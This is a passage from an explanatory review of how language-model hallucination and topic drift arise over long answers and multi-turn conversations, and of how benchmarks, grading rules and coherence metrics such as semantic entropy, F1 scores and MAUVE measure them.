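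The results also suggest that an accumulation of unlucky samples was not the main reason the correct facts came first in these biographies. Greedy decoding, which involves no random draws, gave much the same distribution of drift scores as nucleus sampling, though its texts were more repetitive. Spataru and colleagues then tested early stopping and reranking as remedies.

### Longer answers from newer models

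Later work, using different measures, has confirmed that accuracy declines with length. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people at lengths from 100 to 500 words, using greedy decoding. A judge model checked each fact against Wikipedia and, if necessary, Google Search results. The share of supported facts fell from 94.5% in the shortest biographies to 90.5% in the longest. For 140 subjects other than people, such as viruses, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%. The researchers saw no completely irrelevant statements in the responses, so accuracy fell without obvious topic drift.

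They then tested three possible causes using the biographies.

| Possible cause | What they changed | Share of facts supported |
|---|---|---|
| Early errors lead to later ones | Put a false detail in the first sentence | 91.2% in later sentences, against 90.8% without the change |
| The preceding text is too long | Lengthened an "early life" section from 100 to about 400 words | 92.3% in the "career" section that followed, against 92.5% |
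| The model runs out of facts it knows well | Asked for 400 words on one part of a life instead of 200 on each of two | 86.0%, against 88.3% |

Only the last change made a clear difference. Zhao and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o uses its most reliable knowledge first and fills the remaining space with less reliable details. This explanation also fits the Llama 2 biographies, where the decline came early and occurred with greedy decoding too. The evidence for it is indirect, because the researchers observed the model's answers but not the knowledge behind them.

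The negligible effect of an early error differs less in size than it first appears from the effect Chakrabarti found, where one unsupported claim makes another more likely. The correlation between an error in one fact and an error in the next was about 0.1 in GPT-4o's biographies, and Chakrabarti's figures for Qwen3-8B imply a correlation of about 0.2. The kind of error probably matters too, since a wrong birth date gives a model less to build on than a wrong answer that it goes on to justify.

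Running out of facts is a less likely explanation when the model is summarising a long document, since the document supplies them. Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, nevertheless found that unfaithful statements clustered at the end of summaries. They divided each summary into fifths and used a separate model to score, from 0 to 1, how well the document supported each statement. When Llama 3.1 8B, an instruction-tuned model, wrote long summaries of 8,000-token Wikipedia texts, the average score fell from 0.76 in the first fifth to 0.61 in the last. Scores for summaries written by people dipped in the middle and then recovered, so the decline is not simply a feature of summaries.

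Yang and colleagues looked for a cause in the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. Late in a summary, Llama 3.1 8B gave much more weight to its own text than it had earlier. In Mistral 7B, this weight stayed about even, and the summaries usually showed no such decline. A model that attends less to its source could get facts wrong or drift from the subject, but this comparison of two models shows only a correlation.

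### Drift across a conversation

In a conversation, the model's own earlier replies become part of its input and can lead it away from what the user asked. *Context Branching for LLM Conversations* (2025) summarises a test by Laban and colleagues, who simulated over 200,000 conversations with 15 models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Performance was 39% lower on average when a task came in pieces over several turns than when it came in one message. Models often guessed the missing details, answered too early and then failed to recover.

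The model's own earlier replies cause part of the damage. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) repeated the test on math word problems but removed the model's past replies from the context, and performance partly recovered. In some conversations, a detail the model had invented early on persisted for several turns and led to a wrong final answer. In others, an earlier reply led the model to misread the task.

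A separate issue is whether the damage keeps growing. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that it levels off. By drift they mean departure from the user's original goal or instructions. In one experiment, models rewrote a passage over eight turns under fixed rules about format, tone and length, while the user kept asking for changes that conflicted with those rules. In another, models played customers with a fixed goal, such as exchanging a keyboard. At each turn, the researchers computed the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities of the model and those of GPT-4.1, which served as the reference. Their account of how this divergence, D, changes is

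Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ + g(Dₜ) + ηₜ − δₜ

The function g describes the systematic change at each turn, η is random variation, and δ is the effect of a reminder that restates the goal. If g tends to lower D when it is high and raise it when it is low, D will hover around a stable level. The estimate of that level comes from fitting a straight line, a + bDₜ, to the change from one turn to the next and finding where it crosses zero, at D = −a/b. For Llama 3.1 8B in the rewriting task, a was 29.2 and b was −1.43, so the estimated level was 20.4. With reminders, the estimate fell to 17.6 for this model but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for Llama 3.1 70B.

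A negative slope is not strong evidence of a stabilising pull, because noise alone can produce one. If each turn's divergence were a fixed level plus independent noise, lower values would tend to follow unusually high ones, and b would be about −1 even without any drift or pull. Three of the six fitted slopes lie between −0.96 and −1.05. The slope for Llama 3.1 8B with reminders was −2.44, which would imply swings that grow at every turn, so the estimated level of 17.6 means little. Eight turns also give only seven changes to fit.

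There is better evidence for the more modest conclusion that divergence didn't climb steadily over these short conversations, and for the benefit of reminders in the customer simulations. Reminders lowered average divergence by 6–12% in three models, and the average rating from the judge model, OpenAI's o1, rose from 2.7–2.9 to 3.3–3.4 out of 5. Reminders add text to the prompt, so they are not decoding-time control, but their effect shows that the original goal can regain some of its lost influence. Dongre and colleagues did not measure topic drift as such. In one of their examples, Llama 3.1 8B exceeded a word limit but stayed on the subject of photosynthesis throughout.

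Longer tests give mixed results on whether the decline in performance levels off. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used follow-up questions from real patients and a judge model that scored answers from 0 to 100. GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 two turns later, then stayed at about 60. A Llama model's score fell at every turn. Later questions may have been harder, and only 40 of the 238 conversations reached the sixth question. In programming, *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) followed six models through eight rounds of changing requirements. Depending on the model, 40–73% of the programs lost behaviour that had worked earlier, and later rounds seldom restored it.

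Errors in the conversation seem to matter more than its length. *KnowMT-Bench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on 801 medical, financial and legal questions, asked either alone or at the end of a conversation of two to five turns. Qwen2.5-14B judged the answers, and the factual score was higher when they covered the required facts without adding unsupported statements. Twelve models had lower factual scores in conversation. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 24.3% to 19.5%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest model in the test, fell only from 28.2% to 27.9%.

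To find the cause, Chen and colleagues replaced Qwen2.5-7B's earlier replies in 100 finance conversations with correct answers written by people. The model then did better than when it saw only the final question, so a long history can help if it is accurate. They also inserted different kinds of text into GPT-4o's conversations. False statements related to the question did the most harm, and unrelated statements did less, whether true or false.

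*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found a similar effect in a much simpler task, where models had to look up numbers and keep a running total. As *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) summarises the result, errors in the history caused further errors in Qwen3 models from 4 to 32 billion parameters, and larger size didn't help, but letting the model reason before answering removed the effect. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* also found that Gemma 3 12B did better when shown only the most recent turns, a remedy that works only if the task doesn't depend on anything older. Taking a majority vote among several attempts helped very little.

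Chen and colleagues also tested a sudden change of topic. They placed a question from an unrelated field before each test and measured how Qwen2.5-7B answered the final question.

| Setting | Factual score | Hallucination score |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 19.9% | 3.5% |
| Question alone, after an unrelated question | 19.5% | 3.4% |
| Conversation | 17.7% | 3.8% |
| Conversation, after an unrelated question | 20.5% | 4.8% |

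The unrelated question had almost no effect on a question asked alone, but when it came before a full conversation, it raised both the factual score and the hallucination score. Chen and colleagues suggest that it disrupted the model's usual cautious style in conversation, so the model gave more of the required facts and also contradicted more of them. They tested only one small model, and they measured how a change of topic affects accuracy, not whether the model itself wandered. Studies need to report both scores, because the factual score alone would have made this change look like an improvement, and the hallucination score alone would have made it look like a loss.

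### When drift and hallucination share a cause

The clearest common cause is that a model has to keep generating text after it has run out of information about the subject. It can then repeat itself, invent details or move to another subject. Only the last is topic drift, but ending the text at the right moment would prevent all three.

Text already in the context can also cause hallucination and topic drift at once. Spataru and colleagues gave Llama 2 70B examples of how to consult a question-answering program while writing biographies. After finishing a biography, the model sometimes added a made-up, off-topic paragraph about how to call the program, because the examples had given it a second subject to continue. An invented detail in an early reply can also change the subject of the rest of a conversation.

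In other cases, hallucination and drift have separate causes. More knowledge would correct a model that scores "Sydney" above "Canberra" as Australia's capital, but not one that drifts from bees to Manchester by association, since it may already know the facts about both. Making the prompt influence each word more strongly would correct the drift but not the factual error.

Reducing topic drift could increase factual errors. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-4o was more accurate when it divided 400 words between two parts of a person's life than when it used them all on one. For early life and personal life, accuracy was 85.4% when the words were divided and 82.5% when they were not. Both versions stayed with the same person, so neither had drifted from the prompt. But the difference suggests that a decoding method that holds a model to a narrow subject may push it beyond what it knows,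 unless the method also lets the model stop.

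## How hallucination is measured

A grader decides whether a statement is a hallucination by comparing it with a known answer, a supplied document, the web, or other answers from the same model. Each comparison can find some errors but not others. The grader is usually a language model, and results can change depending on which model is used. Hallucination rates from two studies may therefore measure different things.

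### Short questions with known answers

The simplest tests pair each question with a reference answer. The model answers from memory, a grader checks its answer against the reference, and the score is the share of questions the model got right.

Many results for decoding methods come from TruthfulQA, an early test that Lin, Hilton and Evans published in 2021. Its 817 questions are designed to draw out common misconceptions, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. In one version, the model writes an answer, and people or a trained judge model rate whether it is true and whether it is informative. "I have no comment" counts as true, so a model that declines every question gets a perfect score for truth. It gets zero on the combined score, which counts only answers that are both true and informative.

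In the other version, researchers compute the probability the model gives to each answer on a prepared list, and the model writes nothing itself. MC1 is the share of questions on which the one correct option gets the highest probability. MC2 is the total probability of the true answers divided by the total for the whole list. MC3 is the share of true answers that get a higher probability than every false one. If the true answers to a question have a combined probability of 3% and the false ones 1%, MC2 is 75%, although the model would write something that isn't on the list 96% of the time. A decoding method can raise MC2 without making the model's own answers any more truthful, so it matters which version a study used.

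The leading models now score too high on TruthfulQA for it to distinguish between them. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) call it and other early question sets saturated in *SimpleQA Verified*. OpenAI's harder replacement, SimpleQA, uses only short factual questions because they are easy to grade. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced SimpleQA, leaves open whether a model that improves on short answers also improves on long texts.

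Haas and colleagues found wrong reference answers and many near-duplicates in SimpleQA, including 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. They cut the set from 4,326 questions to 1,000. When several questions were alike, they preferred to keep one that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered wrongly. This kept the test hard but put those three models at a disadvantage, and GPT-4o scored 3.5 points lower on the new set than on the old one. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), another Google benchmark, uses questions that reflect what many users want to know, but it also keeps only those that are difficult for models. A model that fails 40% of such a test may do much better on everyday questions.

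Even one-line answers can be hard to grade. To find the difficult cases, Haas and colleagues had a judge model grade each response ten times, then read the responses whose grades varied most. One question was how many stars the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify per hour. The reference answer was 200, and a model had answered three per minute, which is 180 per hour. The revised test gives an acceptable range for many numerical answers, usually within 1% or 5% of the reference.

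SimpleQA's grading instructions also cover uncertain answers. The grader marks a response "not attempted" if it lists several candidates without choosing one. But "It may be the case that Obama's child is named James" counts as incorrect, because it settles on a wrong name. Kim and colleagues would not call this a hallucination, so a method that made a model hedge its wrong answers would reduce hallucinations by their definition but leave the SimpleQA score unchanged.

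### One set of answers, three hallucination rates

Hallucination rates are calculated with at least three different denominators. Suppose a model is given 100 questions, answers 60 correctly and 20 wrongly, and declines the other 20. Its hallucination rate is 20% if the denominator is all 100 questions, 25% if it is the 80 the model answered, and 50% if it is the 40 the model did not answer correctly.

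Now suppose the same model guesses on the 20 questions it declined and gets five of them right.

| Measure | Declines 20 | Guesses on all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60 | 65 |
| Wrong answers | 20 | 35 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 65% |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 20% | 35% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions answered | 25% | 35% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 50% | 100% |
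| SimpleQA's F1 score | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| Score if an error costs 1 point | 40 | 30 |
| Score if an error costs 3 points | 0 | −40 |

Only accuracy improves. This is the incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues blame for many hallucinations, and a penalty for errors removes it. If a correct answer earns one point, declining earns nothing and an error costs *k* points, a model that is right with probability *p* can expect

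p − k(1 − p)

points from answering. This is above zero when p is greater than k / (1 + k). To make guessing pay only above a confidence threshold *t*, the test should therefore charge t / (1 − t) points per error. At a threshold of 75%, an error costs three points: a model that is 80% sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 70% sure loses 0.2. At 90%, an error costs nine points. The right threshold depends on what an error would cost the user, and Kalai and colleagues suggest stating it in the prompt.

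With a penalty of three points per error, the careful model in the example scores zero because its 20 errors cancel out its 60 correct answers. A model that declines every question also scores zero.

SimpleQA's F1 score is a weaker deterrent. It is the harmonic mean of two shares, correct answers out of all questions and correct answers out of those attempted, which simplifies to

F1 = 2 × correct / (all questions + questions attempted)

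Each additional attempt adds 1 to the denominator of F1 and, on average, 2*p* to its numerator, where *p* is the probability that the answer is correct. A guess therefore raises the score on average whenever *p* is more than half the current F1. Gemini 2.5 Pro led SimpleQA Verified with an F1 of 55.6% in September 2025, so it could gain by guessing whenever its answer had more than about a 28% chance of being correct.

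The two shares can give very different pictures of the same models. In those results from Haas and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted 98.9% of the questions and was right on 55.9% of its attempts, while Claude Opus 4 attempted only 35.5% and was right on 54.1%. Claude Opus 4's F1 was 28.3%, about half that of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it gave wrong answers to only about 16% of all questions, compared with about 44% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

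### AA-Omniscience and its latest scores

AA-Omniscience builds the penalty into its main score. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) developed the original version at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. An automated system wrote its 6,000 questions on 42 topics, such as law and software, from authoritative sources. The models had no access to tools and were prompted to answer only if they were confident.

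A judge model then sorted each answer into one of four groups. For a question about the energy content of coke made from coal, with the reference answer 24.8, it would mark "24.8" as correct, "25" as partially correct, "28.0" as incorrect and "I don't know" as not attempted. The main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so an error cancels out a correct answer, and guessing raises the expected score when confidence is above 50%. The hallucination rate is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of answers that were not fully correct, which is the version that gives 50% in the example above.

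In the first results, from November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. A model that declined every question would have scored zero and ranked fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but note that every model they tested attempted at least 42% of the questions.

Scores have since risen, and the test has become harder. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 has 3,000 questions, after the company removed those that had become too easy, corrected others and added new ones. Scores on version 1.1 are not comparable with those on earlier versions. The judge has also changed to GPT-5.6 Luna. When Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the judges for several of its tests in August, the same models scored slightly higher.

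In early December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum effort setting led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with a score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. The difference implies that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. The company defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all questions the model didn't answer fully correctly, here 21% of the total, so the rate is roughly 57%.

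Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates on the same page, at 4% each. When they did not give a correct answer, they nearly always declined or gave a partial one, so at most about 4% of all their answers were wrong. The rest were not all correct. Neither model had one of the three highest overall scores, the lowest of which was 64, so their accuracy was at most about 66%. Claude Fable 5.2 therefore answered more questions correctly, but the two Gemini models gave fewer wrong answers. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, had the third-lowest hallucination rate, at 8%. A model can do well on this measure even if it answers few questions correctly, as long as it declines most of the others.

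A comparison on the older version shows how the denominator can exaggerate a change. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 72.6% for Claude Fable 5.1, up from 63.6% for Claude Fable 5. Accuracy also rose, from 65.4% to 67.2%. As a share of all questions, wrong answers rose only from about 22% to about 24%, and the two models' overall scores were level.

### Long answers split into claims

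A biography or a medical explanation may contain dozens of statements, some true and some false, so a single rating of the whole text is not very informative. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna et al., 2023) introduced the approach that most later tests follow. A language model splits the text into short claims, each containing one piece of information. For each claim, a program retrieves passages from Wikipedia, and a judge model labels the claim as supported or unsupported by those passages. The score is the share of supported claims, averaged over the texts in which the tested model did not decline to answer.

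FActScore can mislead in several ways. A biography that gives only three safe facts scores 100%. A true claim that Wikipedia omits counts as an error. Each claim may also be true on its own while the biography as a whole is false, as when it combines the careers of two people with the same name. If a decoding method makes answers shorter or vaguer, its FActScore may rise even if the model states no more true facts than before.

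*Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tries to correct for length with a score called F1@K. The score is the harmonic mean of two shares: supported claims out of all claims, and supported claims out of *K*, the number of supported facts a user would want. The second share is capped at 100%. If *K* is 64, an answer with 20 supported claims and 5 unsupported ones has shares of 80% and 31% and scores 45%. An answer with 50 supported claims and 20 unsupported ones has shares of 71% and 78% and scores 75%. The second answer scores far higher despite having four times as many unsupported claims. If *K* were 20, the first answer would score higher.

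Wei and colleagues also replaced Wikipedia with Google Search. In their method, SAFE, a language model writes a search query for each claim, reads the results and repeats this up to five times before it reaches a verdict. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) points out that SAFE receives only the short extracts on a results page, not the pages themselves. If the evidence is in a table or a footnote, SAFE may reject a true claim, and an ambiguous extract may lead it to accept a false one. The test questions that came with SAFE have also become too easy. Fan and colleagues cite hallucination rates of about 1% on them for GPT-5 models without web access.

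Another approach compares long answers with a reference answer that experts have checked. In KnowMT-Bench, the conversation test described earlier, Chen and colleagues used one model to split each answer into statements and another to decide whether the reference answer supported each statement, contradicted it or did neither. They also ran the comparison in reverse to see how many of the reference facts the tested model's answer covered. The factual score combines the share of statements supported in each direction, and the hallucination score combines the share contradicted.

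Both scores can be low because of the middle verdict. Suppose an answer makes 20 statements, of which the reference supports five, contradicts one and doesn't address 14. Only 5% of the statements count as false, although some of the 14 may be invented. The hallucination score is therefore a minimum, and a method could lower it by replacing contradictions with inventions about matters the reference never mentions. The judge's verdicts were also imperfect, with an F1 score of 83.6% against the majority view of human annotators on 1,687 pairs.

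### Faithfulness to a supplied document

When the model has a document to work from, the grader can check whether the document supports each sentence or claim in the model's summary or answer, without relying on outside knowledge. Some researchers use a small classifier trained to recognise when one text follows from another, and others prompt a large model. The score may be the share of claims that are supported or the share of texts with no unsupported claims.

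The share of claims that are unsupported can differ widely from the share of summaries that contain an unsupported claim. Suppose each claim in a summary has a 3% chance of being unsupported, independently of the others. A summary with ten claims is then fully supported with probability 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%, so the hallucination rate is 3% per claim but about 26% per summary. Longer summaries with more claims would raise the per-summary rate even if the per-claim rate stayed the same.

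A model can also avoid unsupported claims by saying very little. A summary that only copies the document's first sentence is faithful but may be useless. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi et al., 2025) addresses this by disqualifying responses that do not properly answer the user's request before checking the rest for support. Fan and colleagues object that this type of test partly measures how well a model follows instructions, since a model may add a true fact from memory because it ignored an instruction to use only the document.

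### Conversations with checked citations

HalluHard (February 2026) combines long answers, several turns of conversation and sources that a grader can check. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. After each of the first two answers, another language model writes a follow-up question. Every question comes with an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

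The grader takes up to five cited claims from each answer. It searches the web, opens the full text of likely sources, including PDFs, and selects the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words. It then checks whether the cited work exists and whether it supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination. In one example, a model cited the SimpleQA paper for the claim that SimpleQA's questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper exists, but it requires questions whose answers do not change over time.

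Programming answers rarely cite sources, so the grader instead checks for software packages, imports and functions that don't exist. A response containing even one of these counts as a hallucination. The average across the four fields therefore combines percentages of claims with percentages of responses.

Without web search, GPT-5.2-thinking had the lowest average hallucination rate, 53.8%, and Claude Opus 4.5 had 60.0%. These rates are high partly because the newer questions are difficult and partly because of how hallucination is defined. A true claim with the wrong citation counts as a hallucination, and a model without web access has to recall its citations from memory. Claims without any citation are left out. The 60.0% rate is therefore not the share of Claude Opus 4.5's statements that are false.

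In the three fields with citations, hallucination rates generally rose in later turns, and 3% to 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn reappeared. In programming the rates fell, apparently because the follow-up questions were narrower. Fan and colleagues also report that the rates changed little across temperature settings, which suggests that more cautious sampling alone would not help much on this test.

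To check the HalluHard grader, two postgraduate students spent about ten hours judging ten responses from the research field, which contained just over 120 claims. They agreed with each other on 92.5% of the verdicts about content. The grader agreed with their joint verdict on 87.9%, compared with 81.8% for SAFE. The difference is about seven claims, which is thin evidence that the HalluHard grader is better. If it is wrong about 12% of claims, its errors may explain a gap of a few points between two models.

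### What web search changes

Models with web search get almost everything right on tests of short questions. Haas and colleagues report near-perfect results on SimpleQA Verified when models can use tools, and Fan and colleagues cite a score of 95.1% for GPT-5-thinking with search on the original SimpleQA. These tests are therefore useful mainly for measuring what a model can recall without tools.

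On HalluHard, search halved the average hallucination rate for Claude Opus 4.5 and lowered it by less than a third for GPT-5.2-thinking, but the effect varied greatly between fields.

| Hallucination rate | Claude Opus 4.5 | With search | GPT-5.2-thinking | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research questions | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
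| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

In two cases, the rate was slightly higher with search. Where the rate fell, search did more to correct citations than to make claims match the cited sources. On research questions, the share of GPT-5.2-thinking's claims with a faulty reference dropped from 28.1% to 6.4%, but the cited source still did not support 51.6% of its claims, down from 73.8%. This was partly because the models could not open PDF files from the links they found, so they often cited papers they had not read in full. Claude Opus 4.5 cited more encyclopaedias, which may explain its lower rate.

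Chen and colleagues likewise found that giving models retrieved documents reversed the loss of factual accuracy in conversation. Search and retrieval provide a useful standard for decoding-time control, though neither is a form of it, because they show how far errors fall when a model gets information it lacked.

### Detection without reference answers

A user who asks a new question has no reference answer to check the model's response against. Several methods therefore sample several answers to the same question and measure how much they agree, on the theory that made-up answers will vary from one sample to the next.

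Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this into a single number. They sampled several answers and used a language model to group those with the same meaning, so that "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" count as one answer. If pᵢ is the share of probability in group *i*, the semantic entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Semantic entropy, *H*, is zero if all the answers mean the same thing and rises as they spread over more meanings. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give 2.3. If *H* exceeds a chosen threshold, the system warns the user or declines to answer.

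In the Canberra example from the first section, the three probabilities (66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%) give an entropy of 0.83. If the scores of "Canberra" and "Sydney" are swapped, the model is usually wrong, but its entropy is still 0.83. Entropy depends only on how the probabilities are spread, not on which answer has the highest one. A model that answers "Sydney" every time has an entropy of zero and looks completely reliable by this measure.

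Errors of this type are common. The two-answer check that Kalai and colleagues tested missed about a third of the wrong answers from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4, and about two thirds of those from Claude Opus 4.5. Disagreement can also be harmless, since a model asked to name a river in France may give a different correct answer each time.

Decoding settings also affect semantic entropy. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduces the entropy in the Canberra example from 0.83 to 0.44, although the model itself has not changed, and greedy decoding normally reduces it to zero. A control method that concentrates probability on fewer tokens would have the same effect. If researchers used semantic entropy to judge such a method, they could mistake greater consistency for greater accuracy.

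For long texts, *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) checks each sentence of a model's passage against other versions written by the same model. This finds details that appear in only one version, but it misses errors that appear in all of them.

Researchers usually score detectors by AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher warning score than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. AUROC doesn't measure how often a warning is justified, which also depends on how often the model errs. Suppose a detector flags 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. If half of a model's answers are wrong, 80% of the warnings are justified. If only 5% are wrong, about 17% of the warnings are justified, so the same detector gives mostly false alarms when the model is more accurate.

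## How staying on topic and coherence are measured

Researchers have no reference answer for checking whether a text stays on topic or is coherent, so they rely on similarity scores, comparisons with human writing, counts of repeated phrases, and ratings by people or judge models. These measures can disagree about the same texts. In *Adaptive Blockwise Search*, Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek-7B write several candidates for each stretch of a reply and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. On a set of harmful questions, perplexity improved from 37.8 to 10.7, but the average similarity of neighbouring sentences worsened slightly, from 0.35 to 0.32.

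### Similarity to the prompt

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, such that texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two embeddings, a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The numerator is found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. ‖a‖ is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but this example uses two. If the prompt is (3, 4) and the continuation is (4, 3), the numerator is 12 + 12 = 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. A continuation at (4, −3) would have a similarity of 0.

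Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, measured coherence as the similarity between prompt and continuation, so a continuation that copied the prompt would score a perfect 1. With OPT-13B, an older base model, greedy decoding produced extremely repetitive text but scored higher than nucleus sampling on news (0.65 to 0.62), Wikipedia articles (0.63 to 0.55) and stories (0.51 to 0.48). Li and colleagues point out that repeating one sentence forever is a way to avoid topic drift.

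Embeddings also reflect more than the topic. *A Novel Approach to Scalable and Automatic Topic-Controlled Question Generation in Education* (2025) compared generated exam questions with a reference question. BERTScore, which compares texts through the embeddings of their words, gave one model's questions 0.859 whether they were on the assigned topic or a different one. A Wikipedia-based measure of relatedness gave the on-topic questions 0.615 and the off-topic ones 0.070, and it also agreed better with people's judgements of 30 question pairs. BERTScore may have failed to separate the two groups because embeddings also reflect that a text is a question, which makes all questions look somewhat alike.

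### Movement within a text

Quamar and colleagues' coherence score leaves out the prompt and averages the similarity of each sentence to the next. For a text with m sentences whose embeddings are s₁ to sₘ,

coherence = (1 / (m − 1)) × Σ cos(sᵢ, sᵢ₊₁)

A text that changes the subject gradually can do well on this score. Suppose the prompt "Explain how honeybees make honey" has the embedding (1, 0), and the reply has four sentences with these made-up embeddings:

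| Sentence | Embedding | Similarity to previous sentence | Similarity to prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker bees dry nectar with their wings. | (1, 0) | – | 1.00 |
| The bee is also an emblem of Manchester. | (0.87, 0.50) | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Manchester grew quickly as an industrial city. | (0.50, 0.87) | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Its railway to Liverpool opened in 1830. | (0, 1) | 0.87 | 0.00 |

The coherence score is 0.87, although the last sentence has nothing in common with the prompt. Comparing the whole reply with the prompt would reveal only part of the problem, because their similarity would still be 0.71 if the reply's embedding were the average of the four sentence embeddings.

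*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) compares neighbouring sections of a text and also takes an average over all pairs of sections. For the four sentences above, that average is 0.60, which does reflect the change of subject. Only a comparison with the prompt, as in the last column, would also detect a reply that was off topic throughout.

*Projected Autoregression* measures the shift between a text's beginning and its end by counting shared words. If A is the set of nouns, verbs and adjectives in the first third and B is the set in the last third, then

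drift = 1 − (words in both A and B) / (words in A or B)

Across 50 prompts, a 3-billion-parameter model had a drift score of 0.454 with greedy decoding and 0.906 with nucleus sampling, where a lower score indicates less drift. Greedy decoding scored lower only because it repeated the same words. With a repetition penalty, its score rose to 0.966.

Text that stays on topic can also get a high drift score. If the first third of a reply uses "bee", "nectar", "hive" and "wing", and the last third uses "bee", "honey", "comb" and "wax", the two parts share one of seven distinct words, so the score is 0.86. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) used word overlap to compare repeated answers to the same prompt. Nicholson warns that this measure counts harmless rewording as a change and can miss subtle shifts in meaning.

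### Likeness to human writing, and repetition

MAUVE compares a whole collection of generated texts with a collection of human ones. It sorts the embeddings of all the texts into clusters and records the share of each collection that falls into each cluster. Let P be the shares for the generated texts and Q the shares for the human texts. For each λ between 0 and 1, MAUVE forms the mixture M = λP + (1 − λ)Q and plots the point

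( exp(−c × KL(P‖M)), exp(−c × KL(Q‖M)) )

Here KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence and c is a constant, usually 5. The MAUVE score is the area under the resulting curve, and a score near 1 means the collections match closely. Suppose the texts fall into two clusters, and the first holds 80% of the generated texts but only 50% of the human ones. At λ = 0.5, the point on the curve is (0.76, 0.79), whereas two identical collections would give (1, 1).

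MAUVE does not measure whether each text fits its prompt. If researchers computed it from the continuations alone, shuffling those continuations among the prompts would not change the score, even though nearly all of them would then be off topic.

MAUVE can also favour incoherent text. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation*, found that two small diffusion models, which refine a whole passage at once instead of writing it token by token, had MAUVE scores of 0.89 and 0.87, while GPT-2 Large scored 0.77. But a judge model rated the diffusion models' text below 1 out of 10 for coherence and GPT-2 Large's text 2.0, and people in a blind evaluation also favoured GPT-2.

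Diversity scores count repeated phrases. Li and colleagues multiplied three ratios, for runs of two, three and four words:

diversity = ∏ₙ₌₂⁴ (distinct runs of n words / all runs of n words)

For "the bee the bee the bee", the score is 2/5 × 2/4 × 2/3 = 0.13. Because repetition lowers the score, diversity is a useful check on similarity to the prompt. In the news test, greedy decoding scored 0.08 for diversity and nucleus sampling scored 0.92. But a string of random words also scores 1.0 if no pair of words recurs. When Li and colleagues removed the part of their method that excludes implausible tokens, diversity rose from 0.89 to 1.0, while MAUVE fell from 0.92 to 0.01 and similarity to the prompt fell from 0.69 to 0.23.

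Perplexity has the opposite weakness because predictable text scores well even if it is dull or repetitive, so lower perplexity is not always better. In tests by Liu, Zhu and colleagues, text from GPT-2 Large had a perplexity of 6.7, compared with 18.9 for human text.

### Ratings by people and judge models

People can judge topic and coherence directly. Li and colleagues asked crowd workers which of two continuations of the same prompt was more coherent, or whether they were similar, and asked about fluency separately. For stories by GPT-2 XL, 63.6% of judgements favoured contrastive decoding on coherence and 31.8% favoured nucleus sampling. On fluency, 49.0% favoured nucleus sampling and 40.4% favoured contrastive decoding. The instructions defined coherence as staying on topic, so these judgements are more direct evidence about topic drift than most coherence scores. But they only compare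 one text with another, so the preferred text may still have drifted off topic.

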